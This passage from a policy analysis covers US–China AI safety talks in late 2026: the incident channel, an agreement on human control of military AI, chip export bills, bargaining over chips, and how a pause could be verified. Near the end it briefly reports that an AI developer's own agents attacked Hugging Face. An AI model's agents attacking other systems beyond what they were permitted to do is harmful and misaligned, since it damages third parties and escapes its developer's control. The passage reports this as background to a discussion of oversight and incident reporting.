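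The case for congressional influence is slightly stronger on testing. Reports of Bessent's September proposal describe only a way for the two countries to notify each other of incidents. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said he also expected them to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the meantime, both the senators and the Problem Solvers Caucus had asked for cooperation on testing. But testing is an obvious second subject for any talks on AI safety, and his officials could have thought of it on their own.

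Trump changed his tone more than his policy. After seeing Xi again in November, he talked about "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Between the two meetings, Trump had signed the voluntary accord with six technology companies, and his party had lost both chambers in an election in which many voters said AI mattered to them. Either event probably influenced him more than a letter from the opposition did.

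Documents could settle some of this. A draft of Bessent's proposal from before 18 September would show that the House letter did not prompt it. A briefing note that cites a letter, or an official's testimony that the administration added an item to satisfy Congress, would be good evidence of influence. So would a concession that Trump had resisted and Beijing had not requested. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand the papers and question the officials, which they could not do when they wrote their letters.

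### What the talks have produced since September

Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the next exchange was due by November. Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November and discussed trade, Taiwan and Iran as well as AI. Xi called for better communication about AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by early December, so it is unclear whether specialists have met.

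The incident channel has also made little visible progress. In his November speech Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish it, as the White House had said in September. To be useful, the channel needs a definition of a serious incident, officials who will answer at any hour, and some protection against either side using a report for propaganda. None of these appears in the public accounts.

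The main new result is an understanding about weapons. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first phrase covers every military decision, while the second covers only major actions. Nobody can check the exact terms, because no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

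This goes further than Lieu and Markey's request in that it isn't confined to nuclear weapons. It also matches the senators' call for human control over autonomous systems. But Xi had been asking for human control since September, so Trump may have accepted it because it was the easiest thing to get. Both countries' armed forces are still expanding their use of AI. In the week after the September summit, the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Approving each recommendation within seconds would not give a person control over the decision.

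The leaders' next chance is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where AI will have to share the agenda with trade. Their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and they have not completed a planned set of tariff cuts. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect American chip restrictions to strain the relationship further.

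### The pressure to deny China chips

In the week of the September summit, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, pressed Trump to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment that makes them. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader over Van Hollen, who had organised the letter about a pause. The contest was about much more than AI, but its result means that Schumer will set the agenda in January.

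Chip restrictions also have strong Republican support, which the pause lacks. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful but not top-ranking AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, according to licensing records released by Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. None had shipped by then.

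Lawmakers are now trying to put parts of four bills into the annual defence bill. Crowell & Moring also expect that Congress may act on chips before the new members arrive.

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and Chinese access to them over the internet. An earlier version would have let Congress block individual sales, as it can with arms exports.
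- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of confirming where they are.
- The MATCH Act deals with chipmaking machines, and would press allied countries to adopt American limits.
- The BLADE Act is a newer Senate bill whose provisions are also under discussion.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, both want chip restrictions in the final defence bill.

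### How a chip law would affect the bargaining

Suppose that, on some scale, American chips are worth 15 to China and avoiding limits on its AI is worth 10. If Congress bans chip sales, or Trump allows them, regardless of what China does, Beijing gains nothing by accepting the limits. It comes out 5 ahead by agreeing only if the sales depend on the limits.

A permanent ban would therefore take away something the president could trade. Trump has suggested that China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones are available, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A law with a fixed performance limit could rule that out, while one covering only the best chips of the day might not. But Trump has shown no sign of wanting to trade chips for AI safety, and he approved the H200 without asking for any limits on Chinese AI.

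The chips may also be worth less to China than they were. Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for the H200 as Chinese firms develop their own chips. In the example, even a conditional offer fails if the chips' value falls below 10. But Bessent thinks the Chinese alternatives are many years behind. Access also evidently still matters to Beijing, which objected strongly on 17 November to a new American rule against using restricted chips through data centres abroad and threatened countermeasures.

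Trump could also use the bill as a threat, telling Xi in Miami that Congress will cut off the chips unless China makes a serious agreement. The support of both House leaders makes this believable. But the threat gives China a reason to agree only if agreeing would prevent the cutoff, and Trump can't promise that. Congress could override his veto, as it did after he vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020. A bill better suited to bargaining would impose the restrictions on a set date and let the president waive them if China accepted verified limits on frontier development. Congress would have to trust Trump not to waive them in exchange for a soybean deal, and many members have lost that trust over the past year.

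The effect on verification depends on which bill passes. The location checks in the Chip Security Act would help inspectors verify a limit on large training runs by showing where powerful chips are, but they would not show what a chip is computing or cover chips that China makes itself. A complete ban on sales would make chips harder to track by pushing Chinese developers towards hardware that no American law can trace. It would also slow the growth of Chinese computing power, leaving less to inspect and a larger American lead. The ban is probably the better choice for someone who expects no agreement, but location checks with conditional sales look better for someone who thinks one is possible.

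### Bills that would direct the president to negotiate

Sanders introduced his bill to ban superintelligence in the Senate on the day of the senators' letter, and Greg Casar introduced it in the House on the day of the summit. The bill calls for international agreements. The Standard describes the bill's pause, proposed department and prison terms, but mentions no deadline for the president to open talks. The pause would end once the new department was ready, whatever China did, which gives Beijing little reason to negotiate. By contrast, the 1992 law on nuclear tests gave the president a deadline and made the American halt depend on what other countries did.

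The more moderate bills focus on companies in the United States. In November Jacobs and Don Beyer, who had both signed the House letter on China, outlined a SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency powers, but no instruction to negotiate with anyone. The sponsors may have left diplomacy out to keep a Republican partner, or because it would have sent the bill to another committee. The chip bills also don't direct the president to seek an AI safety agreement with China, although the MATCH Act would involve bargaining with allies.

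An instruction to negotiate would be weak by itself, because a president could comply by holding one unproductive meeting, and might argue that Congress had no right to choose his diplomatic aims. A duty to report what the United States had proposed and how China had replied would be harder to evade, and the reports would have answered several questions that the September talks left open.

### The case against a deal, and the replies

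Many opponents expect China to cheat. Chang Jun Yan, who studies military affairs at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, told the BBC that a deal was "next to impossible" because both countries treat AI as part of their core security. Amodei said the "toughest aspect" of the problem was what to do if China did not honour a slowdown. The senators themselves were unsure how consistently China applies its existing rules on testing and registering AI.

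Sanders and the senators reply that Washington and Moscow made verified agreements without trusting each other. The 1987 treaty partly supports them. Inspectors watched the two countries destroy almost 2,700 missiles, but the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. Missiles are also much easier to count than AI models, which developers can copy like any other file. An AI agreement would probably have to cover chips, data centres and electricity supply instead, and both governments would have to admit inspectors to sites they consider secret.

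A second objection is that a pause would waste the American lead. Trump's version is "whoever wins SI wins". In principle, a mutual pause preserves the lead because both sides stop where they are, but secret work would erode it. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and a pause lasts a year. If China secretly continues at half its normal speed, it makes six months' progress and the lead shrinks to two months. If inspectors catch the work after three months and the United States resumes its own, the lead shrinks by only six weeks. Imperfect verification can therefore be enough if it detects secret work quickly relative to the size of the lead.

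Nobody knows whether it could be. The recent record on chips is discouraging. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, had smuggled restricted chips to China. The department restricted exports to it only in November 2026, after the scandal over Huang. If American officials struggle to track American products through a friendly country, they will find it harder to monitor Chinese data centres that run on Chinese chips.

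Bessent argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He told CNBC that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", but OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Safety groups want both countries to slow down mainly because a lead over China gives no protection against a system that its American developer can't control. Opponents who think developers will solve the control problem in time can still reasonably prefer to keep racing.

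The incident channel avoids most of these objections because neither country has to stop anything or admit inspectors. But it requires each government to know about the incidents it is supposed to report. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, was the first to disclose it, and no federal law requires American developers to report such incidents to the government. Until Congress passes one, American officials may have to rely on companies' blog posts for the information they give Beijing.
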